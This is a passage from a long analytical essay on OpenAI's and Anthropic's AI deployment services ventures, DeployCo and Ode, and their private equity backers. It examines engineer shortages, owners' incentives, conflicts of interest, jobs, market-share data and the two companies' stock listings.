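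Unlike the acquisitions, this would increase the number of people who can do the work. The budget comes to $10,000 per engineer, a tiny fraction of the price of buying a firm. At the pace in the example above, 10,000 trained engineers could finish more than 6,600 engagements a year. But many will build systems only for their own employer, and nearly all would have to qualify within about twelve months for Anthropic to meet its target.

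The programme is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believes the shortage is real, because the company is paying to train people who will work for other companies. Anthropic also stands to benefit, since an engineer who learns the job on Claude while working on a Claude project is likely to recommend Claude afterwards.

By October Anthropic had issued more than 175,000 certificates to people who had learned to use Claude, about twice as many as in August. It probably wouldn't have needed the new programme if those had been enough. Experience of getting a system into daily use at a large organisation seems to be scarce, and it is not yet clear whether one supervised project provides enough of it. If it does, the shortage could be much smaller by 2028, and the ventures may have paid a high price in 2026 for skills that soon became common. If it doesn't, the badges won't help much and the engineers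 at Tomoro and Fractional will stay valuable.

### Are the models too weak, or about to be too good?

A sceptic might say that the ventures contradict their owners' advertising. If a model is as capable as OpenAI and Anthropic claim, a team of engineers shouldn't have to spend six months setting it up to process invoices. Reuters noted the same tension in May.

The usual reply is that much of the work has little to do with a model's abilities. Even a brilliant new accountant needs a login, permission to see the accounts and someone to explain why one supplier always bills twice. Similarly, however capable a model is, someone at a hospital has to give it access to records and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

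This reply is partly right, but the accountant would learn most of the rest by asking colleagues, while companies still pay engineers to give a model the same knowledge. BBVA's credit-risk tool is evidence for both sides. An OpenAI engineer's redesign made it much more accurate, so the bank's own team had not been getting all it could from the technology. But the bank needed a person to suggest the design, which a sufficiently capable model might have proposed itself. The objection is sound against anyone who promises that a business can buy AI and see results the next day, but much weaker against the claim that the models can do valuable work once someone has set them up properly.

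The opposite worry is that better models will soon do the engineers' job. Taylor, who runs Ode, told The Information that Anthropic's own tools could do much of the work that companies want. The State of AI took this to mean that a few senior engineers could outperform a much larger conventional team. It could equally mean that clients will eventually use the tools without Ode. Casper's work looks the most vulnerable because it connects Claude to common office software, and Anthropic could build those connections into its products.

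How far this could go depends on how much of the work is building. In the earlier invented example of a tool for a network of physician practices, the first project took 60 weeks of engineers' time, of which 45 went on building the tool and its connections and 15 on testing and working with staff. If AI did nine-tenths of the building, the project would take:

45 × 0.1 + 15 = 19.5 weeks.

Each engineer could then serve about three times as many customers. If AI did all the building, 15 weeks of other work would remain, so each engineer could serve at most four times as many customers unless AI also took over some of the testing and the conversations with staff. AI might well do some of the testing, but persuading a doctor to change how she writes her notes seems likely to need a person for longer.

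If engineers work four times as fast, the ventures will still need all of them if customers want four times as much work. Taylor said that chief executives have "a long tail of AI engineering needs", meaning many smaller projects that aren't worth doing at today's prices. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible, since a project that costs $3 million today would find many more buyers at $750,000. The ventures would then keep their engineers busy while earning less from each project.

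Both objections could also be true at different times. Deploying models may take a lot of engineering work in 2026 and much less by 2029. The ventures would then have only a few years to sell engineers' time at a high price, which is a good reason to buy teams that can start immediately.

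## Private equity firms as investors and first customers

If the ventures have only a few years to sell engineers' time at a high price, they need customers quickly. Those customers were supposed to come from private equity firms' portfolios. According to this explanation, the firms can introduce a supplier to the companies they own and have strong reasons to do so.

### How an owner can introduce a supplier, and what it can't do

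A private equity firm that owns most of a company usually controls its board, which appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and sets the targets for managers' bonuses. A partner who sits on several boards can recommend the same supplier to each company. Large firms also employ operating teams, specialists who work with all the companies the firm owns. Rodney Zemmel's team does this at Blackstone, according to The State of AI's *Anthropic Goes All In on Services With the Official Launch of Ode* (2026). Some firms negotiate joint contracts for products such as insurance and software, so a supplier can agree prices and legal terms once for many customers.

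Vista, a private equity firm that specialises in software, used its influence as an owner to promote generative AI in its companies. According to Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report*, it required each of its more than 85 companies to submit generative AI goals every year and quantify the benefits. Vista also organised a council where chief executives shared what they had learned. The blog essay *DeployCo Is Here* (2026) contrasts a majority owner, who can replace managers who resist a change, with a consultant, who can only recommend it.

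But an owner can't make a project succeed by ordering it. The chief executive may agree to meet Ode's engineers, but the head of billing decides how much time her staff spend explaining their work to the engineers. Each company also has its own data. Budgets are separate too, and often so are lenders, so one company's cash can't simply pay for another's project. A tool for a garage-door manufacturer won't help an accounting firm much, and 0100 Conferences' *AI x Private Equity* points out that portfolios span many industries and that some companies are far more digital than others.

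Private equity ownership can even hinder AI adoption. BCG (2025) lists quarterly EBITDA targets among the obstacles because they discourage the heavy spending that a large AI project needs. It also lists the holding period of about five years, which may end before the project pays off. Chief executives whose bonuses depend on this year's profit also have a good reason to postpone a project that won't pay off until next year.

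### What a project is worth to an owner who plans to sell

Private equity firms usually price a company as a multiple of its EBITDA, so a lasting rise in profit is worth several times as much when they sell. In this illustrative example, a portfolio company pays $3 million for a project that raises its EBITDA by $2 million a year, after the cost of running the model. The company recovers its fee in eighteen months. If the owner then sells at ten times EBITDA, the project adds to the price:

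$2 million × 10 = $20 million.

At the same multiple, a much smaller lasting gain of $300,000 a year would still cover the fee. An owner could also pay $15 million for five projects, gain nothing from four of them, and still make money if the fifth added $20 million in value. A family that never plans to sell its business would get only the extra yearly profit, so it has less reason to take the risk.

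Most of the $20 million is payment for future profits that may not happen. If competitors install similar tools and cut their prices, the company will have to cut its own. The project adds $10 million to the sale price if customers end up with half of the gain, and nothing if they end up with all of it. *DeployCo Is Here* warns that the two ventures could cause these price cuts themselves by putting agents into the same industries. It also cites as a warning the payments company Klarna, which replaced about 700 customer service workers with AI and, by the essay's account, reversed course after service got worse.

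A lasting gain also adds little to the sale price if the buyer doesn't believe in it, perhaps because the seller has only six months of figures or the tool depends on engineers who are about to leave. If the buyer accepts only $500,000 of the $2 million, the project adds $5 million to the price. If the buyer accepts none of it and the sale happens a year after the project, the owner has spent $3 million and received $2 million.

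Buyers can also overestimate how much AI adds to a company's value. *DeployCo Is Here* describes an owner who buys a services company at eight times EBITDA, adds AI and sells it as a technology business at twelve times. If EBITDA rises from $10 million to $12 million, the company's value rises from $80 million to $144 million. At the old multiple, the extra profit would account for only $16 million of the $64 million increase. The other $48 million comes from the buyer paying a higher multiple. Fortune (2026) reports that 85% of buyers consider AI-enabled finance capabilities when valuing companies, though it is unclear how much more they pay.

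### Why the investors wanted to take part

The investors hoped to make money from the ventures. Axios wrote that they might be building AI-native versions of McKinsey, which could produce giant returns. They also knew they understood little about AI and wanted ready access to expertise for companies they owned or might buy. For instance, an engineer who knows what the next model will do could warn a firm against buying a software company whose product that model will replace.

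Private equity firms had a more urgent worry about the software companies they already owned. According to Axios, they had hundreds of billions of dollars in software, and AI was destroying much of its value. A stake in Ode is far too small to hedge against those losses. If a firm's $20 billion in software companies loses a tenth of its value, the firm loses $2 billion, and a $300 million stake in Ode would have to grow nearly eightfold to make up for that. The engineers are a more useful defence than the stake if they can help a threatened software company rebuild its product.

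Huxiu's *AI部署浪潮下FDE角色崛起* (2026), based on interviews with two people who work at AI companies, adds a motive the private equity firms were less likely to advertise. The firms need to persuade pension funds and other backers to invest in their next fund, and a partnership with OpenAI puts them visibly at the forefront of AI. The timing fits this motive, as The Information noted that news of the ventures came just before the firms were due to meet their backers at the Milken Institute's annual conference. Until then, people had been asking what the firms would do with overvalued software companies and when they would return cash to their backers.

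Private equity firms were slow to return cash to their investors because they were struggling to sell companies. Sharpless AI's *Why This Is PE's AI Moment* puts the median holding period at six years and counts 16,000 companies that private equity firms have held for more than four years. Sharpless sells AI and benefits if owners feel pressed for time, but The Information's account of the conference supports the same conclusion.

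Investors measure returns per year, so selling a stake later for the same price lowers a fund's return. If a fund puts $100 million into a company and sells its stake for $200 million after four years, it earns 18.9% a year. If the sale takes six years, the fund earns 12.2% a year. To earn 18.9% a year over six years, it would have to sell for $283 million. If the company is valued at ten times EBITDA and its debts are unchanged, the extra $83 million requires another $8.3 million of annual EBITDA.

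Private equity owners once relied more on borrowing to raise their returns. Sharpless now attributes 25% of the value private equity firms create to financial engineering, down from 51% in the 1980s, and 47% to improvements in the business, up from 18%. An owner with an unsold company and expensive debt therefore has a strong reason to try anything that might raise EBITDA within two years.

An owner could get all of this by hiring a services company, without investing in one. Thoma Bravo, a large software investor that made its own agreement with Google in April, reportedly turned down a similar investment because it already had direct access to OpenAI and Anthropic. This claim comes from *Labs build their own consultancies* by Mentat, an aggregator, so it is only a lead. If it is right, the firms that did invest probably wanted a financial return, or priority in getting scarce engineers,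 as well as access to the labs.

### How many customers the portfolios have supplied

OpenAI's figure of more than 2,000 businesses counts the companies that DeployCo's partners sponsor, and OpenAI has not published how many of them have hired DeployCo. Conservice, which TPG owns at least in part, is the only portfolio company that clearly has. In July, DeployCo planned to start with OpenAI's long-standing customers. The partners' portfolios have therefore brought DeployCo little visible business.

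The return OpenAI guaranteed to DeployCo's outside investors may be part of the reason. Unless DeployCo becomes far more valuable, they are due the same amount however many customers they bring it. They still gain if a project improves a company they own, but they have less reason to find DeployCo customers than common shareholders would.

Ode has drawn many more of its customers from its investors' portfolios. According to Le Fil IA, its investors own about half of its several dozen clients, including at least six Blackstone companies. If Ode had 40 clients, roughly 20 would be portfolio companies, a small share of the hundreds its investors own. Ode couldn't have served many more clients, because in August it had about 160 engineers, enough for around 50 teams of three.

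Blackstone discovered Fractional AI while introducing AI at its own companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* (2026). Some of Ode's portfolio clients might therefore have hired the same engineers anyway.

The State of AI calls the arrangement a "closed loop", in which investors supply the customers whose fees make the investment look successful. It argues that a contract won against Accenture would be better evidence of quality than one from a shareholder's own company. That is fair, but about half of Ode's clients come from outside its investors' portfolios. Some of these clients may still have heard of Ode through its investors, and nobody has published how many competitive bids it has won.

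Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, has the most impressive figures of the portfolio clients. Three-person teams from Ode are helping it build a "digital doorman" business, with cameras that recognise familiar faces and alert people to packages. Before the venture, Chamberlain expected the business to make at most $160 million a year, but it now expects $500 million by 2030, according to Parekh's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Both figures are revenue forecasts, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to Ode.

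### Citrin Cooperman

The work of Citrin Cooperman, an accounting firm that Blackstone part-owns, is closer to the ordinary office work that the ventures want to change. Citrin Cooperman (2026) announced in August that it had hired Ode to find and introduce uses for AI in its tax, accounting and advisory work. It wanted insights about individual clients to help its staff give better advice, and it expected the first tools within months. Ode's engineers have been mapping how auditors work in order to find tasks for AI agents, according to Parekh. Neither company has published results.

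The firm has more than 3,300 professionals, so it could use a successful tool many times over. But if it bills by the hour, it has the same problem Ode's Eddie Siegel described for consultants. When AI cuts a ten-hour job to seven hours, the firm bills 30% less unless it switches to a fixed price or fills the other three hours with paid work. This may be one reason the announcement is about more advice for clients and not faster tax returns.

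Citrin Cooperman's structure also limits what an owner can order. Ode's client is the advisory company, Citrin Cooperman Advisors, while a legally separate, licensed accounting firm under the same brand performs the audits. Blackstone has influence over the advisory company but presumably can't tell the auditors how to do their work.

Ode recently hired Citrin Cooperman to do its accounting, so Blackstone has a stake in two companies that are each other's customers. There is nothing improper about this, and the sums may be small, but anyone who buys either company will want to know whether the two companies charged each other what they would charge an unrelated customer.

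Le Fil IA doesn't explain why Blackstone's teams preferred performance bonuses to letting Ode take stakes in clients like Citrin Cooperman. A plausible reason is that a bonus can be limited to the part of the business Ode worked on. With a stake, Ode would also share in the gains from Blackstone's other improvements. If it owned 2% of a company whose value rose by $100 million, it would gain $2 million, even if its work accounted for only a fifth of the rise.

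DeployCo's investors may face a similar choice. According to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Send Engineers to Rescue Enterprise Pilots*, DeployCo plans to earn money from fees, shares of product revenue, and products it owns jointly with customers. A portfolio company that agreed to share revenue or ownership would keep less of what the engineers built.

### Owning both the supplier and the customer

An owner with a stake in a supplier might push its companies to hire that supplier even when the work isn't worth the price. Doing so with Ode would bring little immediate profit. If a company that Blackstone wholly owned paid Ode $3 million for a useless project, Blackstone would bear that loss. If Ode made a 20% profit on the project, Blackstone's one-fifth share would be only $120,000.

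The calculation changes if Ode's own value depends on its growth. If a different Blackstone company paid Ode for a useless $3 million project each year, each company could present the fee to a future buyer as a one-off cost and exclude it from the EBITDA used to set the sale price. Ode, however, would receive $3 million of revenue every year. If investors valued Ode at ten times revenue, this would add $30 million to its value and $6 million to the value of Blackstone's stake. That is twice the cost of one project, so a second year of waste would cancel the gain.

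The people who pay for a project may also be different from those who profit from it. A private equity firm manages several funds, each with its own backers, and one fund may own the customer while another owns the stake in Ode. A pension fund that invested only in the customer's owner would pay for the project and get no share of Ode's profit. The customer's managers and minority shareholders could be in the same position.

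Confidentiality is a further problem when one supplier serves competitors. Ode has also been mapping auditors' work at Baker Tilly, another accounting firm that serves mid-sized businesses. Each firm would like Ode's engineers to use what they learned at the other, but would not want them to share its own best methods with a competitor.

The investors have responded to some of these concerns. TPG says its companies remain free to choose other AI suppliers. Ode's backers plan to sell its services well beyond companies owned by private equity firms, which would make it less dependent on their influence. Zemmel has defended the quality of Ode's staff, telling the Wall Street Journal that it had "a senior engineering team" and not "a bunch of kids who just learned AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). These responses are reasonable,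 but a chief executive may not feel free to reject a supplier that the chair of the board part-owns. Competitive bids, with the results disclosed to the funds' backers, would be more reassuring.

### Dependence on one family of models

A private equity firm that uses one AI supplier for all its companies may also end up with the same model in all of them. Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* (2026) reports that IBM warned against this in May, arguing that companies would need a mix of large general, specialised and custom models, along with access to their own data. IBM competes for the same customers. IBM (2026) also praised private equity firms' ability to repeat a successful AI method across dozens of companies, and called execution the hard part. Constellation Research thought that IBM wanted a share of the business but "isn't wrong".

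Relying on one family of models makes an owner vulnerable to price rises. If each of thirty companies spends $500,000 a year on a model and the price goes up by half, each loses $250,000 of EBITDA. If the companies are valued at ten times EBITDA, the portfolio is worth $75 million less. The owner could threaten to switch to a rival's model, but only if the companies had built their systems to make switching practical.

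Activant Capital, a venture capital firm, thinks the ventures' incentives make this worse. Independent services firms have to make a profit on their work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can use engineers to sell more model usage. If they sold that usage to their ventures at cost, no independent firm could match their prices. A customer might get a cheap project but end up with a system that makes far more model calls than it needs. The argument fits DeployCo better than Ode, because investors other than Anthropic own about 80% of Ode, and their shares in Ode gain nothing when a client's model bill goes up. Some of these investors, reportedly including Blackstone, do benefit because they have also invested in Anthropic itself.

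Siegel compares choosing a model to choosing a programming language, which matters but isn't most of the work. Ode's willingness to use rivals' models supports this view. The investors have also avoided relying on one supplier. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, The Information mentioned reports of another AI partnership between Google, Blackstone and the private equity firm KKR. Having more than one supplier protects Blackstone more than it does a portfolio company whose billing system runs on Claude.

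Anthropic, too, has more than one way to reach private equity customers. On 19 May it named the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as a preferred consultant for private equity, according to KPMG (2026). A portfolio company can therefore get help with Claude from KPMG instead of hiring a company that its private equity owner part-owns.

### What happens to jobs

In the example of the $3 million project, the extra $2 million of EBITDA equals 25 jobs if it comes entirely from wages and each employee costs $80,000 a year. Instead of laying people off, the company could leave positions empty when people quit, or grow without hiring. But if everyone stays, does the same amount of paid work and goes home earlier, EBITDA doesn't rise.

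Raising profit through sales takes longer. At a 20% profit margin, the company would need another $10 million of revenue to earn the same $2 million. An owner who hopes to sell within two years may prefer to cut staff, because a lower wage bill shows up in the accounts almost immediately.

The ventures and their investors mostly talk about growth. Chamberlain is developing a new business, and Citrin Cooperman's chief executive, Alan Badey, said AI would let professionals focus on advice and relationships. In a May survey by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, 20% of chief executives expected AI to cause significant job cuts, down from 46% in January 2025, according to Parekh. But at the Milken conference, The Information's reporters got the impression that Wall Street and Silicon Valley were racing to automate white-collar work in law, healthcare and insurance.

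The interviewees in Huxiu's article also thought that new revenue offered more than cost cuts, which is probably true for some companies. But Ode's bonuses usually depend on EBITDA, which rises equally whether a division earns another dollar or spends one less on wages. Unless a contract rules out job cuts, the company's managers and owners decide whether the increase comes from new revenue or lower wage costs.

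## The contest for business customers before the stock market listings

Reporters explained both ventures as part of a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to sign up businesses before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since listed and published detailed accounts, while OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. There is now enough evidence to see how the race has gone and roughly how much the services companies contributed.

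### Where the two companies stood in the spring

Anthropic was catching up quickly. In May it announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. A run-rate scales up sales from a short recent period to a full year, so Anthropic hadn't earned $47 billion in any one year. Its revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, close to the run-rate it had announced.

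About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which relied on unaudited figures from press reports. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time. The data came from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. OpenAI was reportedly missing its internal revenue targets.

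OpenAI was already in advanced talks with private equity firms in mid-March, before it lost this lead, so the loss can't have been why it started DeployCo. It could have seen the lead shrinking, though. Anthropic moved ahead before its own venture, Ode, existed, so Ode did not contribute to that gain.

### Revenue since then

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That is fourteen times its revenue in the first half of 2025. An amendment on 2 November added figures for the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table's figure for January to March is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure.

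| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | – |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about 47% |

Revenue grew 47% in three months, which is unusually fast for a company of this size but a third of the previous quarter's rate. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown.

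Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the shift in spending mostly to the models. Customers disliked several versions of Claude, the rules on storing customers' data put some of them off Anthropic's most capable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, differences in model quality over a few months moved far more money than Ode could have, and engineers working on customers' sites could have done little to change that.

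Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed the high price of computing capacity rented at short notice, and also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter. OpenAI's revenue for those three months was therefore less than $11.6 billion, and its losses widened sharply. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, so OpenAI may have narrowed the gap since.

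### How much of the money comes from businesses and from programmers

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 consisted of $13.06 billion from customers who pay by usage and $3.22 billion from subscribers, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). Usage made up 80% of the total. The press reported the same figure in the spring for businesses' share of revenue, but the match is a coincidence, because some subscribers are companies and some customers who pay by usage are individual programmers. If nearly all the usage revenue came from businesses, company subscriptions would bring their share above 80%.

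The number of Anthropic customers that had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from about 20 at the end of 2023 to about 950 in September 2025 and more than 11,900 a year later, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). But the top five customers still brought in about a quarter of the company's $33.3 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each.

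Ode has several dozen clients, and its best-known project cost a few million dollars. If 40 clients each paid $3 million, Ode would collect $120 million in all, less than the roughly $185 million a day that Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

Much of Anthropic's growth came from programming. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who did not use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of business users who did use it spent up to $1,500 a month. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June note for the research firm PitchBook, had already listed the company's reliance on coding as a risk.

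OpenAI has the same problem, if Ramp's customers are typical. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of October's AI spending that Ramp could trace to a department. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, considers expanding spending beyond coding one of the clearest challenges for AI companies.

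That makes the ventures seem more useful than their size suggests. Prior authorisations at a clinic, utility bills at Conservice and audits at Citrin Cooperman are all non-engineering work. Programmers can often install a coding tool themselves, but a billing department usually needs help connecting a model to its records. It would make sense for both companies to pay for help with non-engineering customers before they run out of programmers to sell to, although neither has given this as its reason.

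### What the market share figures count

Ramp reports the share of its customers that pay each AI company. Its data cover more than 70,000 American firms, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). In May, 41% of these firms paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI. By October the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%. Сизов dates Anthropic's lead to May, while Axios dates it to April, perhaps because Ramp publishes each month's data in the following month.

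People often call these figures market shares, but a firm can pay both companies. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI at all in October, so the share that paid both was at least:

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%.

At least half of the firms that buy AI therefore buy it from both OpenAI and Anthropic. One company can gain a customer without the other losing it, and the two compete largely for a larger share of each firm's spending.

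Ramp's index counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends $20 million, and Ramp has declined to publish how much OpenAI and Anthropic each receive. Of the revenue the two companies earn from Ramp's businesses, 80% comes from 1% of those businesses. The index is also a poor guide to American business as a whole, because Ramp is popular with technology firms and many large enterprises use other providers. Its adoption rate of 56.8% is nearly three times the rate the Census Bureau found in the spring.

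Ramp probably misses some of Anthropic's customers too. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from about 11% in 2023. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon, for example, may appear in payment records only as an Amazon customer.

Surveys can reach large companies that Ramp doesn't serve. One of the best known comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that questioned 495 American decision-makers, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if readers believe that Anthropic is winning. Its choices about whom to ask and how to define the market could favor Anthropic, though the survey isn't necessarily wrong. Even a random sample of 495 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, too wide to confirm a lead like the one in Ramp's October data.

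OpenAI and Anthropic count business customers differently. OpenAI's "more than one million businesses" includes any firm that has adopted its products, while Anthropic's 11,900 includes only firms that spend above a high threshold. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show which company is ahead. Revenue from businesses would be the best measure. Anthropic comes close to publishing it, and OpenAI may have to when it lists.

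On the available evidence, Anthropic leads, but not securely. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's models by 0.5% from the month before, and on OpenAI's by 2.1%. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Ramp's figures don't show this so far, but they leave out most of Anthropic's largest customers.

### One listing completed and one postponed

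Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June, which let the American regulator review it before the public saw it. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had done the same, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). At that point, both companies seemed likely to list within months of launching their ventures, as reporters had predicted.

In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth continued, and that they shouldn't worry if Anthropic went first. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its losses were growing, Anthropic had just overtaken it on revenue, and it had earlier signalled that it might hold out for a higher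 price.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing and sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Its last private funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and ended the day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

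Some of Ode's backers had a larger interest in that price than in Ode. Blackstone, Sequoia and GIC took part in Anthropic's funding round in May, and Goldman Sachs is the first bank named on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They would have welcomed new business customers for Anthropic before November, even if Ode made no money.

But Ode seems to have played little part in the case Anthropic made to investors. Anthropic's revenue breakdown doesn't list services separately. Its roadshow video, a presentation for prospective shareholders, has eleven chapters. According to Anthropic, three of them feature customers: the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, Accenture and the insurer AIG. All three are very large, whereas Ode was meant to serve mid-sized companies. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built around AI that helps develop better AI, without which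 Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals.

### How services could help a company sell its shares

The main benefit is that customers use the models more. The median business in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while businesses in the top 10% spend $801. For a firm with 200 employees, those rates come to about $39,000 and $1.9 million a year. Most of the heavy spenders are technology and finance companies, so a garage-door maker is unlikely to reach the higher figure. But if engineers closed a tenth of that gap in a single project, a firm of that size would pay AI companies about $190,000 more each year.

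Extra use was less profitable for Anthropic in 2026 than might be expected, because the company had to rent some of its computing capacity at high short-term prices. It should become more profitable as the capacity Anthropic has contracted for arrives. Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully notes that it can't cancel 70% of them by value. Once that capacity arrives, Anthropic must pay for it whether or not customers use it, so it will badly need new kinds of demand.

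Services could also make customers harder to lose. Сизов points out that businesses readily move between the two companies when one releases a better model. A programmer can switch by choosing another model from a menu, but a hospital would have to test its authorisation tool again. Rolfes counts such switching costs among Anthropic's protections.

Anthropic already looked very strong to investors on net revenue retention, a measure of customer loyalty, which was about 900% in September. That rate normally means that customers from a year earlier, counting those who left, now spend nine times as much in total. The calculation excludes individual subscribers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth seems to have come from customers it already had. It achieved nearly all of this without Ode, so services would matter more for keeping those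 customers once their spending levels off.

Some customers don't want to commit to one supplier. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because another supplier could suddenly overtake the rest. Such a buyer may hire the engineers but insist on a system that works with any model.

A third benefit of deployment services is that they can help customers justify what they spend on AI. Axios warned in June that Anthropic's business revenue could become its weak point if customers pushed back on their AI bills. A customer who can show that a tool saved $2 million is less likely to cancel it than one who doesn't know what a $10 million bill paid for. Services help with this only if the engineers measure the results, which neither venture does reliably yet.

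### How services could hurt

Selling engineers' time is less profitable than selling access to a model that already exists. In an illustrative example, a company has $10 billion of model sales with a gross margin of 60%, so $6 billion remains after the direct costs of serving customers. It adds $1 billion of services at a margin of 30%, which leaves another $0.3 billion. Its overall margin becomes:

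(6 + 0.3) ÷ (10 + 1) = 0.573, or 57.3%.

The company earns more than before, but its margin is 2.7 points lower. That could matter because investors often value companies at a multiple of revenue and pay a higher multiple when margins are high. At $83 a share, they paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If they value the model sales in the example at 22 times revenue and the services at twice revenue, the services add $2 billion to a company worth $220 billion. But if the lower margin makes investors see the company as partly a consulting firm, and they value the model sales at 21.5 times revenue, those sales are worth $5 billion less.

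Anthropic's gross margin was about 50% in the spring, and the company had told investors to expect 77% by 2028, according to press reports cited by Futurum Group. It therefore had reason to care about the lower margin on services, but Ode is currently too small to have much effect. Adding $120 million of services revenue at a 30% margin to a year of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter pace would lower a 50% margin by less than 0.05 percentage points.

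Whether the effect appears depends on ownership. Because OpenAI controls DeployCo, it normally has to add all of DeployCo's revenue and costs to its own, line by line. Anthropic has a minority stake in Ode, so it would usually record only its share of Ode's profit or loss, on a single line. Contracts can change this treatment, because they can give a company control of a business without majority ownership.

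If each venture took in $150 million and spent $250 million, OpenAI would add the full $100 million loss to its operating results, even though outside investors own more than a quarter of DeployCo. Anthropic would report a loss of about $20 million on one line, and its revenue and gross margin wouldn't change. If the work led Ode's clients to use more Claude, Anthropic would still receive the revenue from that use.

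Anthropic may have chosen a minority stake in Ode to keep low-margin work out of its accounts before the listing, though nobody at the company has given this as a reason. The timing fits, and a lack of money can't explain the choice, because Anthropic raised $65 billion in the same month and could easily have paid for all of Ode. But Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman may have insisted on equal stakes, or Anthropic may have wanted to reassure the consulting firms that sell Claude. OpenAI also expected to list soon but took control of DeployCo, so keeping such work out of its accounts can't have been its main concern.

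### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have been public companies for more than twenty years, so a coming listing can't explain anything they did in 2026. If they made similar moves, the cause was probably something the whole industry faced.

Amazon's cloud business opened a $100 million Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023, well before the two ventures, to lend its own specialists to customers who were trying to build with AI. Microsoft and Accenture founded their joint company, Avanade, in 2000, when customers needed help installing ordinary business software. Amazon and Microsoft have both since put money into teams of forward deployed engineers, as Millward notes.

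Google also made an agreement with a private equity firm, Thoma Bravo, in April, before either venture launched, and in May there were reports of a partnership with Blackstone and KKR. These deals are weaker evidence of a shared problem, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's talks had been in the news since March and Google may have been responding to them. But they show that a company that wasn't preparing for a stock market listing also wanted to reach these customers through private equity firms.

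The three cloud companies also earn money when a customer uses more computing, whichever model it runs. Amazon can profit from helping a bank install Claude even though it competes with Anthropic for that bank. The cloud companies therefore had good reasons to offer hands-on help regardless of whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead.

Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic explains the timing of their moves better than customers' difficulties with AI, which had lasted for years. Both companies approached private equity firms in the same month, and their launches were a week apart. Rivalry also helps to explain why OpenAI guaranteed DeployCo's investors 17.5% a year while Anthropic offered its investors ordinary shares. OpenAI was losing its lead among businesses and competing with Anthropic for some of the same investors. The stock market listings explain less. OpenAI's guarantee runs until 2031,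 long after any date it has considered for going public, and Anthropic raised a record sum from its listing when Ode had only a few dozen clients.

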